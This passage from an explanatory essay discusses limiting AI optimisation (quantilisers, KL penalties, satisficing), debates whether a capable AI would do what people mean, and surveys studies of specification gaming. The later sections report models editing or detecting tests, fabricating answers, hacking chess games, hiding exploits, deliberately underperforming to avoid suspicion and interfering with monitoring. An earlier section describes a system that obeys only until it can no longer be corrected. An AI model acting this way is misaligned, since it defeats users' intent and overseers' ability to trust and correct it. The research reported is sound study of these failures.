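- a pinball player had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and scores indefinitely, and an optimiser trapped it.

The quantilisers learned from 380 to 3,835 recordings of people playing each game. They did better than the optimisers in all three games. One quantiliser with q at 0.01 clearly beat simple imitation at hopping, but in the other two games the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball is the only one of the three where the theory gives a guarantee, so it should have been their best game. Carey notes that these systems only approximate a true quantiliser, because they learn from a sample of recordings.

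Repetition also weakens the bound. MIRI reports that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a trader makes a certain large trade on one day in a hundred, deciding independently each day. One such trade is harmless, but ten on consecutive days would crash the market. The chance that the trader does this in any given ten days is one in 10²⁰. A quantiliser that chooses afresh each morning with q at 0.01 may make the trade every day, because the bound allows it to multiply the trade's daily probability by 100, from 0.01 to 1.

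Choosing a whole ten-day plan at once would restore the original bound. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length and complexity of the task, so a straightforward search soon becomes impossible.

### Where the base distribution comes from

A generative model learns from examples to produce more of the same kind. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantiliser. For example, a developer could draw 10,000 plans from a language model trained on human plans, keep the best 100 and pick one of them at random. This approximates a quantiliser with q at 0.01.

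Taking the best of n samples, as Gao and colleagues did with their learned judges, has a similar limit. A plan can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its probability in a single sample. The expected harm from the best of 100 samples is therefore at most 100 times the expected harm from a single sample. This is consistent with the falling scores that Gao and colleagues measured, because answers can get much worse before the expected harm rises a hundredfold.

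The bound applies to the distribution the system samples from. If people would blow up the building once in 100,000 attempts but the model proposes it once in 1,000, then with q at 0.01 the limit is 0.1 rather than 0.001. Probabilities this small are very hard to check, because someone would need about 100,000 sampled plans to expect one example of a one-in-100,000 event. People's behaviour may also be a poor guide if the system can do things that no person can.

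A base distribution that gives every possible strategy the same probability offers no protection. One critic calculated that a quantiliser using such a distribution performs about as well as a perfect optimiser restricted to strategies that take fewer than log₂(1/q) bits to write down. If q is one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, and a strategy that short can still be harmful.

Random choice among good options can still help when the score is sometimes wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel (2017)* models an agent whose reward signal is false in some states of the world. The quantilising agent picks at random among states that display a reward of at least δ. If N states qualify and m of them are worth nothing, its long-run average true reward is at least δ(1 − m/N). For example, if 1,000 states display at least 0.9 and ten of them are worth nothing, the agent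 averages at least 0.891. An agent that always goes to the state with the highest displayed reward gets nothing if that state is one of the ten.

Nobody seems to have an established way to make a trained system quantilise by itself, rather than having its proposals sampled and sorted from outside. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called this an open problem. They preferred AIs with diminishing marginal utility, for which each further gain is worth less than the one before. Such an AI would turn down gambles with huge stakes but would still maximise.

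### A penalty for leaving the base distribution

Developers of language models already use a base distribution in a looser way. When they train a model against a learned judge, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

maximise E[U] − βK,

where U is the judge's score, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They hope that a model which stays close to the original won't reach the strange answers on which the judge makes its worst mistakes.

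*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether optimising less makes the instruction safe depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. The paper writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. The error is light-tailed if large values become rare at least as fast as some exponential curve falls, as with a bell curve. It is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls, as with the sizes of large fortunes.

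When the score is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score, however high, with a divergence as close to zero as you like, by producing a tiny share of answers with enormous scores. Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer scores above t is 1/t³. A model could raise its average score by about 15 by producing answers above 1,000 one time in a hundred, at a divergence of about 0.15. Producing answers above a million one time in 100,000 would give the same increase at a divergence of about 0.0003. The remaining answers are the same as before. If the true quality is light-tailed, its average ends up no higher than the original model's as the divergence approaches zero. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation brings no real improvement, which isn't necessarily a disaster.

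The example also shows how this penalty differs from a quantiliser. Under the original model, an answer above a million has a probability of one in 10¹⁸. The new model makes such an answer 10¹³ times as likely with almost no penalty, whereas a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as likely. The difference matters a great deal if one of those answers does immense harm.

However, heavy-tailed error can still be a problem for a quantiliser. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a system that picks a random action from those scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the threshold indefinitely brings the expected true quality back to what it was with no threshold. Raising the threshold is the same as shrinking q, so such a quantiliser loses its benefit as q shrinks, while its limit on harm gets looser.

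The results are much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. If true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected quality without limit.

The researchers tested one small and one medium-sized judge for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although one judge's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger judge would give abnormally high scores. If the best string they found made up 1% of answers, the average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. Picking the best of about 1.7 million answers would produce the same divergence. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

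Light tails would not explain why the gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the scores fell because the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the judge makes errors only on answers of middling quality, and those errors vary more widely than quality does. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a middling answer with a large error. Strong optimisation therefore brings no benefit, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

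A probability can't exceed 1, so the objective P(E | a) has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded scores for this reason, but they point out that capping the average score doesn't work, because a model can reach the cap with a few enormous scores. They also note that capping each score can remove differences that matter. Profits from trading are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with capped rewards would get the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

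### Goals that a system can finish

Besides using a base distribution, designers can limit optimisation by satisficing, which means the system accepts any action that reaches a threshold, such as P(E | a) ≥ 0.85, rather than needing the best one. The explosion and the firefighter both reach this threshold, so the threshold alone doesn't determine which of them the system chooses. A satisficer may even build a maximiser, because that is a very effective way to reach the threshold. According to MIRI, a quantiliser can avoid this if handing control to a maximiser is sufficiently bizarre under its base distribution.

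SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximise, replaces the threshold with an exact target. The agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a number called its aspiration. If the quantity is 1 when E happens and 0 otherwise, the aspiration is a target for P(E). The agent works out the lowest and highest expected values it could achieve, and it can meet any aspiration between them if its world-model is correct.

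An exact target isn't safe by itself. Suppose the rescuer aims for P(out) = 0.9 and can either cause the explosion, which gives P(out) = 0.98, or bar the door, which gives 0. The rescuer can meet the target exactly by causing the explosion 91.8% of the time and barring the door otherwise. SatisfIA makes the same point with a machine that has to restore the Earth's average temperature and picks at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

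The project's algorithm therefore uses moderate actions. At each step, it selects one action with an expected result at or below the target and one with an expected result at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. It then adjusts the target for the next step. In one of the project's examples, an agent shopping for apples can take a bus that reaches the market two times out of three. At the market the agent can buy three or six apples, so the trip yields an expected two to four. A target of three is halfway between these. If the agent reaches the market, it again aims halfway, for 4.5, by buying three or six with equal probability. The overall expectation is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3.

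Many plans usually meet an aspiration, whereas a maximiser typically has only one or a few best plans. SatisfIA uses this freedom to choose plans that score well on general safety measures, such as how much they change the environment. These measures still have to cover what the user left unsaid. The project also aims to have programmers write the decision rule by hand, which rules out using a single trained neural network as the whole agent. An exact target suits the apple example better than the rescue, since nobody wants a system to turn down a harmless way of raising the mother's chances.

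Arbital recommends tasks that a system can complete with limited effort, in a limited region and time. A system asked to paint one car pink should paint one car and stop. Such a system needs less power than one with open-ended goals, and it can ask its user questions before and during the task. Arbital names one disadvantage, which is that users may be tempted to misuse a powerful machine that carries out orders.

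Supporters of limited goals sometimes go further and argue that adding restrictions works better than in the usual stories. One proposal is to ask the system for at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000 and within a year, without causing any deaths. Each restriction makes a takeover harder to carry out, and no real system has unlimited abilities. The restrictions needn't close every loophole, as long as they make harmful plans harder than running the factory. A time limit also prevents the system from spending decades gathering power in secret.

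This is a fair reply to the claim that patching can never help, but whether it holds depends on how the system uses the goal. A probability maximiser with a year to make its paperclips still has a reason to spend that year making success more certain, like the broom with its cauldron. The proposal's author suggests asking for success "with a probability over Y%" instead, but that is satisficing again. Critics add that tight limits would make a system useless for long projects, and that restrictions written by the same people tend to share the same gaps. For example, if one wall has a 50% chance of keeping an intruder out, a second wall reduces the chance of a break-in to 25% only if the intruder needs a different trick to get past it.

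## Why would a system that knows what was meant not do it?

Many people think that a dangerous machine would need none of these remedies, because a machine clever enough to outwit its owners must know that "get her out" doesn't mean "blow up the building". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this objection in a 2023 public debate on AI risk, in response to the story of a machine that is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans as the source of carbon emissions. According to *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023), a LessWrong post, she called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in all respects but still doesn't understand why they made the request.

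### The objection at full strength

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who apparently coined the phrase "dumb superintelligence", criticised the idea of a machine whose intelligence is wildly uneven. In his example, a machine with the goal of making humans happy decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, although every person on the planet objects that this would not make them happy. Yet the same machine is shrewd enough to defeat every attempt to switch it off. Loosemore asked why anyone expects it to pass all the hard tests and fail the easy one, and he argued that people who believe in such a machine have to show that it could exist. He later complained that people had misread him as saying that a machine too dumb to understand "be friendly" is too dumb to be dangerous.

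In a 2013 discussion under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a commenter called Jiro framed the objection as a dilemma. If an AI doesn't know that "make paperclips" means "make paperclips without killing anyone", it isn't superintelligent. If it does know, its owner can tell it to make paperclips in the way the owner means. Jiro also suggested questioning the machine about its plan before agreeing to it. A clueless machine would have no reason to hide an explosion in its plan, so the owner would hear about it and say no. A machine that expected a "no" and went ahead anyway would be malicious, which Jiro considered a different problem.

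### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in September 2013 that the objection overlooks the possibility that a machine may be neither stupid, weak nor hostile and still give no weight to what the speaker meant. Knowledge of the speaker's intention is part of the machine's world-model, and it guides the choice of action only if the objective refers to that intention.

Let M be the event that the result is what the speaker meant. A probability maximiser with a superb world-model could have the exact value of P(M | a) for every plan a, and for the explosion that value would be close to zero. But it selects the plan with the highest P(E | a), a formula that doesn't include M.

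The system still uses what it knows about the speaker whenever this helps bring about E. In the earlier example, P(out) is 0.98 with the explosion and 0.90 with the firefighter. Suppose that a user who hears an honest description of the explosion will forbid it nine times out of ten and send the firefighter instead. Honesty then gives P(out) = 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.90, or about 0.91, while a soothing lie gives 0.98. The maximiser therefore lies, and a better understanding of the user helps it lie more convincingly. Jiro's questioning therefore works only if the system doesn't choose its answers for their effect on E.

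This largely answers Loosemore's charge of incoherence. Disabling the off switch and blowing up the building both raise P(E), so the machine is equally competent at both. It fails the "easy" test only when judged by the intended outcome, which isn't part of its objective.

The reply doesn't show how likely such a machine is. Bensinger assumed that programmers would write the objective themselves and that the system would keep it while it learned. A later critic objected that this proves only that a machine *might* not care what people meant, and that the argument doesn't carry over to language models, whose builders never write such an objective. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that language models do care what people meant.

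### "Then tell it to do what I mean"

Jiro thought the remaining step was simply to tell the system, "Do what I mean, to the best of your knowledge." Another participant answered, "That's not programming, that's again just word-noises." Jiro's instruction affects a computer only if someone has already built the computer to act on such instructions. A programmer can name a procedure doWhatYouMean, but the name doesn't determine what the procedure does.

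Builders who want a system to do what the speaker meant would first have to make the speaker's intention its objective. That system would hardly need the command, because it would act the same way if told only "get her out". For any other system, the command is only more information about the speaker.

Bensinger considered a delayed version, in which programmers tell an early system to drop its first goal and become friendly once it is smart enough to understand what "friendly" means. They have to write that instruction before the system understands the word, so they can't ask the finished superintelligence for help and must supply their own criteria for recognising friendliness. If those criteria are slightly wrong, the mature system will pursue the wrong thing. It may know exactly what its programmers got wrong, but it will correct the mistake only if its objective already favours doing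 so.

He also doubted that building a general interpreter of human speech would be easier than directly describing what people value. Understanding meaning might turn out to be ten thousand separate problems, and interpreting a request might first require a good account of the speaker's preferences. Even a correct interpretation leaves open how the system should carry out the request. Language models have since made interpretation far easier than it looked in 2013, which weakens this part of his case.

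Other readers questioned whether "what I mean" is definite enough to obey. A person's answers about a wish may change with their mood, what they have read recently, or the order of the questions. One commenter replied that the hardest cases to settle are usually those where a mistake does little harm. Someone who wishes for a long life may have no firm preference between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance, and the wrong choice would only slightly displease them. The same person would certainly refuse to be turned into a long-lived fungal colony, even if they had never thought about it. If so, a system can avoid the worst outcomes with an imperfect understanding of what people mean, as long as it acts on that understanding.

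### Learning first, receiving the goal later

A participant called Kawoomba proposed a way to avoid writing the goal too early. The AI would begin with the limited goal of building good models of everything it encounters, without affecting any of it. After a set time it would display "ENTER NEW GOALS". By then it would understand people, so its owner could tell it to adopt whatever goals the owner would most want it to have.

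Critics went for the phrase "without affecting". Every action affects something, and deciding which effects matter requires the very judgement that the AI doesn't yet have. They suggested several ways in which the restriction could go wrong:

- the AI destroys itself, so that it can't affect anyone;
- it kills everyone now, because that prevents larger disturbances to a future civilisation;
- it calculates that all its actions will eventually disturb the atoms in people's bodies about equally, so the restriction rules nothing out.

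Kawoomba suggested letting the AI do nothing but download web pages. A critic thought even this would be enough to lose control, presumably because requesting a page can also run commands on someone else's computer. Giving the AI a stored copy of the internet instead would prevent that. But to be of any use, the AI would eventually have to talk to people, and talking to them would change what they do.

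The best answer in the thread came from someone who asked why the learner needed a goal at all. Modelling the world and choosing actions are separate components of an AI, so designers can run the first without the second. All the strange outcomes on the critics' list come from giving the learner a goal about the world and then trying to restrain it. A language model in its initial training is much closer to the world-modelling component alone. It learns to predict text, and that process doesn't rank actions by their effects on the world.

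*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* explains why writers on alignment long ruled out training a system first and giving it a goal later. They thought a learning system might improve so suddenly that it would escape before anyone could give it a goal, so its builders would have to set the goal at the start, when the system understood nothing. But neural networks have improved fairly predictably during training, so developers can pause training when a model already understands a good deal about people and is still under their control.

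The post describes three ways to use such a pause. Developers can train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which needs relatively few examples because the model already has the relevant concepts. They can build an agent around a language model and state its goals in English. Or they can follow AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's plan for systems with a "critic", a part that scores thoughts and plans. In this plan, they get the system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, record which units in the network become active, and set the critic to give those units a high score.

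All three let the builders point to something the system has learned instead of defining it from scratch. The builders still have to choose the concept or the sentence. A strong search can also exploit the mistakes of Byrnes's critic, as it can with any learned judge. The post predicts only a loose fit with human values, in situations like those in training, and leaves open whether the fit would last through further learning or self-modification. Its claim of predictable progress covers only systems that don't yet direct their own learning.

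### Barnett's function and Yudkowsky's bits

Since 2023 people have mostly argued about this with language models in mind, and they often treat three different claims as one: that a system understands what people mean, that it acts on this understanding, and that it would still do so under much stronger optimisation.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that the system would understand what was meant. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which started much of the debate in October 2023, opens with a note asking readers not to take it as claiming that MIRI had denied this. Barnett was interested in what he called value identification, which means obtaining an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, roughly as ordinary people would. His post points out that an AI can understand human values without supplying such a function, because it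 might lie or stay silent. But people can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a sensible written verdict. Barnett thought this was progress on a problem that MIRI had expected to be hard because human values are so complex.

He concluded that the complexity now matters much less. A builder who has the function doesn't need to write out everything people value, because the objective can use a short reference to the function instead.

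Yudkowsky's illustrative 13,333 bits, however, have to enter a system's preferences. He answered that a model's ability to handle questions about burning buildings shows only that the bits have entered its beliefs, and he compared this gap to the one David Hume saw between "is" and "ought". He also denied that anyone can attach a function to an AI directly, since the function has to take some physical form. If that form is a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments with the button will find that it can get the button pressed by drugging the person or by building a robot to seize it.

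Barnett replied that supervisors could probably stay in control, because judging a result is usually easier than producing it and people can check results using tools that have no goals of their own. Others questioned how inspectable his function is, since a language model consists of hundreds of gigabytes of numbers that nobody can read. A program could also send the same question to a human rater, so the main gain from using a model may be that its answers are cheap and repeatable.

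One participant used an analogy from biology to explain the gap between having the function and using it. Alice wants a line of cow cells that will grow into meat in a vat, which requires about 500 particular gene variants. Bob tells her that researchers have published a formula that scores any genome for this purpose. Alice can now describe her target simply as the genome that scores highest, but she can't edit cells precisely, so she still can't get all 500 variants into one cell. A critic answered that AI developers are no longer in Alice's position, because they have several plausible methods for using what a system has learned to steer it.

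Another commenter doubted that complexity had ever mattered much to the argument. If a goal takes N bits to specify, a random string of that length matches it with probability 1/2ᴺ. At 100 bits the chance is already less than one in 10³⁰, so even a simple goal won't get into a machine by luck, and a goal of 13,333 bits certainly won't. This fits Yudkowsky's range of a hundred to a billion bits, but it also shifts the difficulty away from complexity. Training already gets extremely complex functions into neural networks, so the open problem is to make the right function govern what the system does.

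### Understanding that reaches the action

A commenter called cubefox objected that Yudkowsky's reply covered only half of what language models do. A model trained to follow instructions knows what a request means and, to a large extent, also carries it out as intended, at least when the result is a piece of text. It does this without anyone having given it the 13,333 answers by hand. Cubefox added that such models also carried out immoral requests as intended if they had no further training on human ratings. This suggests that following an intention requires less than the entire human morality the essay asks for.

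The writer Gwern offered a counterexample. Around the start of 2024 he reported that he had asked ChatGPT every week for about a year to write a poem that doesn't rhyme. It almost always rhymed, even after he complained, although it could correctly point out which words rhymed. An older and much weaker model, apparently without the same training on human ratings, wrote an unrhymed poem about pizza at the first attempt, while GPT-4 rhymed all the way through on the same prompt. This counts against one reply's explanation that ChatGPT lacked the ability. Perhaps the training pushed the model towards styles that raters reliably liked, or perhaps the raters marked down unrhymed verse. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the result. By late 2024 ChatGPT avoided rhyme closer to half the time.

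A persistent rhyme is a small failure, but it shows that a real system's behaviour can fail to match its knowledge, and that training can cause the mismatch. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found a similar gap in moral choices. The values that ten leading models professed correlated only weakly (0.3) with those they acted on in everyday dilemmas, and the correlation for people was only slightly higher (0.4).

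*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the opposite view, that language models don't separate knowledge from values. They learn by imitating human argument, which carries human values, so their answers typically have to be both correct and acceptable. The paper infers that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. According to the paper, a language model asked to "Design a system that maximizes paperclip production" will use its knowledge of factories to write an efficient plan, but it will never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because it picks intermediate steps that seem plausible.

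This is a good explanation of why current models rarely behave like the Outcome Pump. They draw their plans from something close to a human base distribution, in which terrible plans are rare. But this doesn't show that a capable model must have good values. The models that obeyed immoral requests had the same knowledge of human values as their better-behaved successors. The example is also less reassuring than it looks because the model's task is to design a maximiser, and a sensible-looking design could still produce a machine that isn't sensible at all.

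### Whether it would last

Evidence that a model acts as people intend today is only indirect evidence of what a much stronger optimiser would do. Some of Barnett's critics argued that GPT-4's verdicts are still a proxy. Its training rewarded answers approved by raters who usually had little time to think. A strong search could therefore exploit its mistakes, as happened with the weaker judges that Gao and colleagues tested.

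An early commenter on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* worried that even a perfect copy of a person's judgement might not be enough. People's sense of what tastes good used to lead them to healthy food. It stopped doing so reliably once manufacturers could search a far larger range of possible foods, though people's tastes had not changed. A superintelligence would search a still larger range, so judgement that identifies good outcomes among familiar options may lead it to choose something worthless.

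Training might also produce a system with some unrelated aim, which follows instructions only as long as this serves the aim. While people can still switch it off or retrain it, it rescues the mother exactly as they wish, and it stops obeying only when they can no longer do anything about it. Its good behaviour under supervision would tell us very little, because a system that really cared about its instructions would behave the same way. A commenter who described this model noted that the failure would never look like a literal-minded genie. The complexity of human values would hardly matter either, because the danger would come from whichever task demanded the most complex system, and that might be inventing nanotechnology rather than respecting moral limits.

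Whether a future system does what it knows was meant may depend largely on how it gets its abilities. Language models learned most of what they can do from texts by people who thought those things worth doing, so their skills come with much human restraint. A system that learned by trial and error, rewarded only for results, would lose that connection, and a method no person would consider could earn it the most reward. Bizarre methods would gain it nothing if people instead rewarded plans they could follow and approve of.

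In the debate with Yudkowsky, one commenter asked at what level of ability he expected instructions to start going wrong, and proposed two observations that might count against his view. In the first, a model that can pursue a goal for months and matches a 99th-percentile person at long computer tasks generally does what people mean and lets them shut it down or modify it. In the second, AIs have taken over much of the economy and scientific research, shops sell strawberries that nanotechnology has made identical down to their cells, and humanity is still alive. The first would show that a system can keep acting on people's intentions up to roughly human ability. The second would be much stronger evidence, because making those strawberries takes abilities far beyond ours. A system that was only cooperating until it had a better chance to disobey could produce either observation, but this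 explanation becomes less plausible as the system passes up more opportunities.

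## Do today's language models follow the letter or the intent?

In ordinary conversation, today's chat models usually do what people mean. They are less reliable when an automatic check decides whether they have succeeded, and sometimes pass it without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. They often call it reward hacking when it happens in training or against a scorer. The way developers train these models helps explain both behaviours.

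### What each stage of training rewards

A chat model writes word by word and doesn't search all possible plans for the one with the highest P(E | a), so it is not a pure probability maximiser. But developers train it in stages, and the last stage uses a rule very similar to the maximiser's.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Those people were responding to what others meant, so this stage should do little to make the model literal. It doesn't teach the model to follow instructions either, since a model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question by writing more questions.

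Developers then train the model on examples of instructions carried out well, and on ratings of its answers from people or learned judges. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The people who write the examples and rate the answers go by what a request means, so this training should push a model towards the user's intent.

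It also teaches the model any other behaviour that happens to score well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes a learned judge that OpenAI built to give its models a "Nerdy" personality. The judge scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models mentioned them more. OpenAI then trained new models on some of those answers, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. Nobody had asked for goblins, so this was not a case of following instructions too literally.

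The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is the probability of passing. Training therefore pushes the model towards a higher P(E), where E is "the tests pass". The user wants a working program, but whether the program works affects the score only as far as the tests measure it, so this is the stage that should produce literalism.

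A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model writes an honest solution in 99% of its attempts, and 60% of those pass. In the other 1% it edits the tests, and 95% of those pass. Each round of training multiplies each method's frequency by its pass rate, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. After ten rounds, the model edits the tests in half of its attempts, and after twenty it does so in 99%. Training could not have reinforced editing the tests if the model had never tried it.

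### Requirements that nobody states

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In most of them, the model has to infer an unstated requirement that any sensible employee would take for granted.

In one setting, the model has to complete several tasks, each described in its own file, but one file is empty. The user says that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. A good assistant would report the empty file. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

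In another setting, the model is short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales. In a third, the model is a user's email assistant, and one of the emails it sorts recommends replacing that assistant with a better one. The researchers compared how often the model told the user to ignore this email with how often it did so when the email recommended replacing a Slack assistant instead. A higher rate for the first email suggests that the model is hiding the recommendation to replace it.

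All the leading models gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. At least one model had a low rate of gaming in most settings, which suggests that the tasks were clear enough to carry out as intended.

The researchers then stated the missing requirement by telling the models not to use the particular exploit. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less on the coding problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that people using a model for real work wouldn't know every exploit in advance, so they couldn't write such exact prohibitions.

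To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of models, including DeepSeek V3 and R1, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. Averaged across models, the increase was 43% in the settings without coding and 301%, to about four times the earlier rate, in the coding settings. The training tasks had included many coding problems, so this is roughly what we would expect if automatic scoring makes models more literal.

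Part of the increase may reflect greater ability. Some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, which would also have limited their ability to cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

### Tasks with no honest solution

It is often hard to tell whether a model has solved a problem honestly, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that a model can't pass honestly. It takes existing programming tasks and changes their tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the model has to write a function that counts certain whole numbers. The correct count in one example is two, but the altered test requires three. A model can pass only by departing from the description, so the pass rate is also the cheating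 rate.

The instructions told the models to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the description and tests conflicted. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of tasks drawn from real software projects when the researchers had changed the expected result of a single test. On short, self-contained programming problems, it cheated on only 2.9%. When the researchers instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the software project tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%.

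For the software projects, Zhong and colleagues checked that the altered tests were impossible to pass honestly. The tests had to fail on both the original correct solution and the unchanged code. The researchers removed the tasks that didn't meet this condition, which were 8.8% of those with one changed result and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. They couldn't check the short problems this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

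Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs detected the test and returned the expected answer. Others counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second one, or returned an object that counts as equal to everything. These methods comply with the rule against editing tests but defeat its purpose, much as the agent in the cauldron story keeps to its limit on moving material and still floods the workshop.

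In an earlier study from Palisade Research, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine that plays far better than any human or any of the models. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game without any prompting, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that some models got help from Stockfish itself.

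The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI's o1-preview, which noted while losing that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". The model distinguished the letter of the instruction from its ordinary meaning and followed the letter. The study shows what models do when an honest win is practically impossible, and they may play very differently against a weaker opponent.

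### Can better wording prevent it?

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of leading AI models, tried several additions to an instruction in its June 2025 report on reward hacking. The task apparently involved speeding up a script for training models. The results, as Rogero gives them, were discouraging:

| Addition to the instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
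| A request to keep to the methods the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The instruction in the second row is very close to "do what I mean", and it didn't help. Rogero's table doesn't give the number of attempts, so the differences between rows may be partly chance, but a rate of 70% or more in every row is hard to dismiss. METR also reported that models which cheated could recognise, when asked, that the user hadn't wanted them to.

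Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating much more by changing the wording of the instructions. They tried four versions on the short programming problems with contradictory tests. The loosest told the model to implement the description, pass all the tests and leave the tests unchanged. The next left out "pass all tests", yet GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest told the model to look for flawed tests and, if it found any, to stop, explain the problem and not tailor the code to pass them. Between the loosest and strictest versions, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%.

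The wording of the instruction mattered less on the larger software projects, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% with a looser instruction and 54% with a strict one. Letting the models end a task by asking for human intervention reduced cheating more. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

These results suggest that giving a model a definite alternative to cheating works better than reminding it of the user's intentions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found something similar with the empty file. When they told the models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. But the option to give up was less effective on their coding problems.

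Developers can also restrict what the model can do. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and avoided this loss of performance, though the models could still write code that recognised a test.

Anthropic found in November 2025 that the wording of instructions during training can affect much more than cheating. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

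Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, worked better. The model may still cheat, but it no longer learns to cheat against its instructions. Developers can then see where their scoring is weak with less risk that the bad behaviour spreads. Researchers don't fully understand why the technique works, and it has known gaps, so Anthropic recommends using it alongside other defences. A plausible explanation is that a model learns different lessons from the same shortcut depending on whether its instructions allowed it.

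### The record in 2026

By 2026 cheating had become common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

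Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It also thinks the exact wording of a task and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks.

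Anthropic's system cards from the same year contain similar cases. Several appear in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it. Anthropic also found signs of this in the network's internal activity in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

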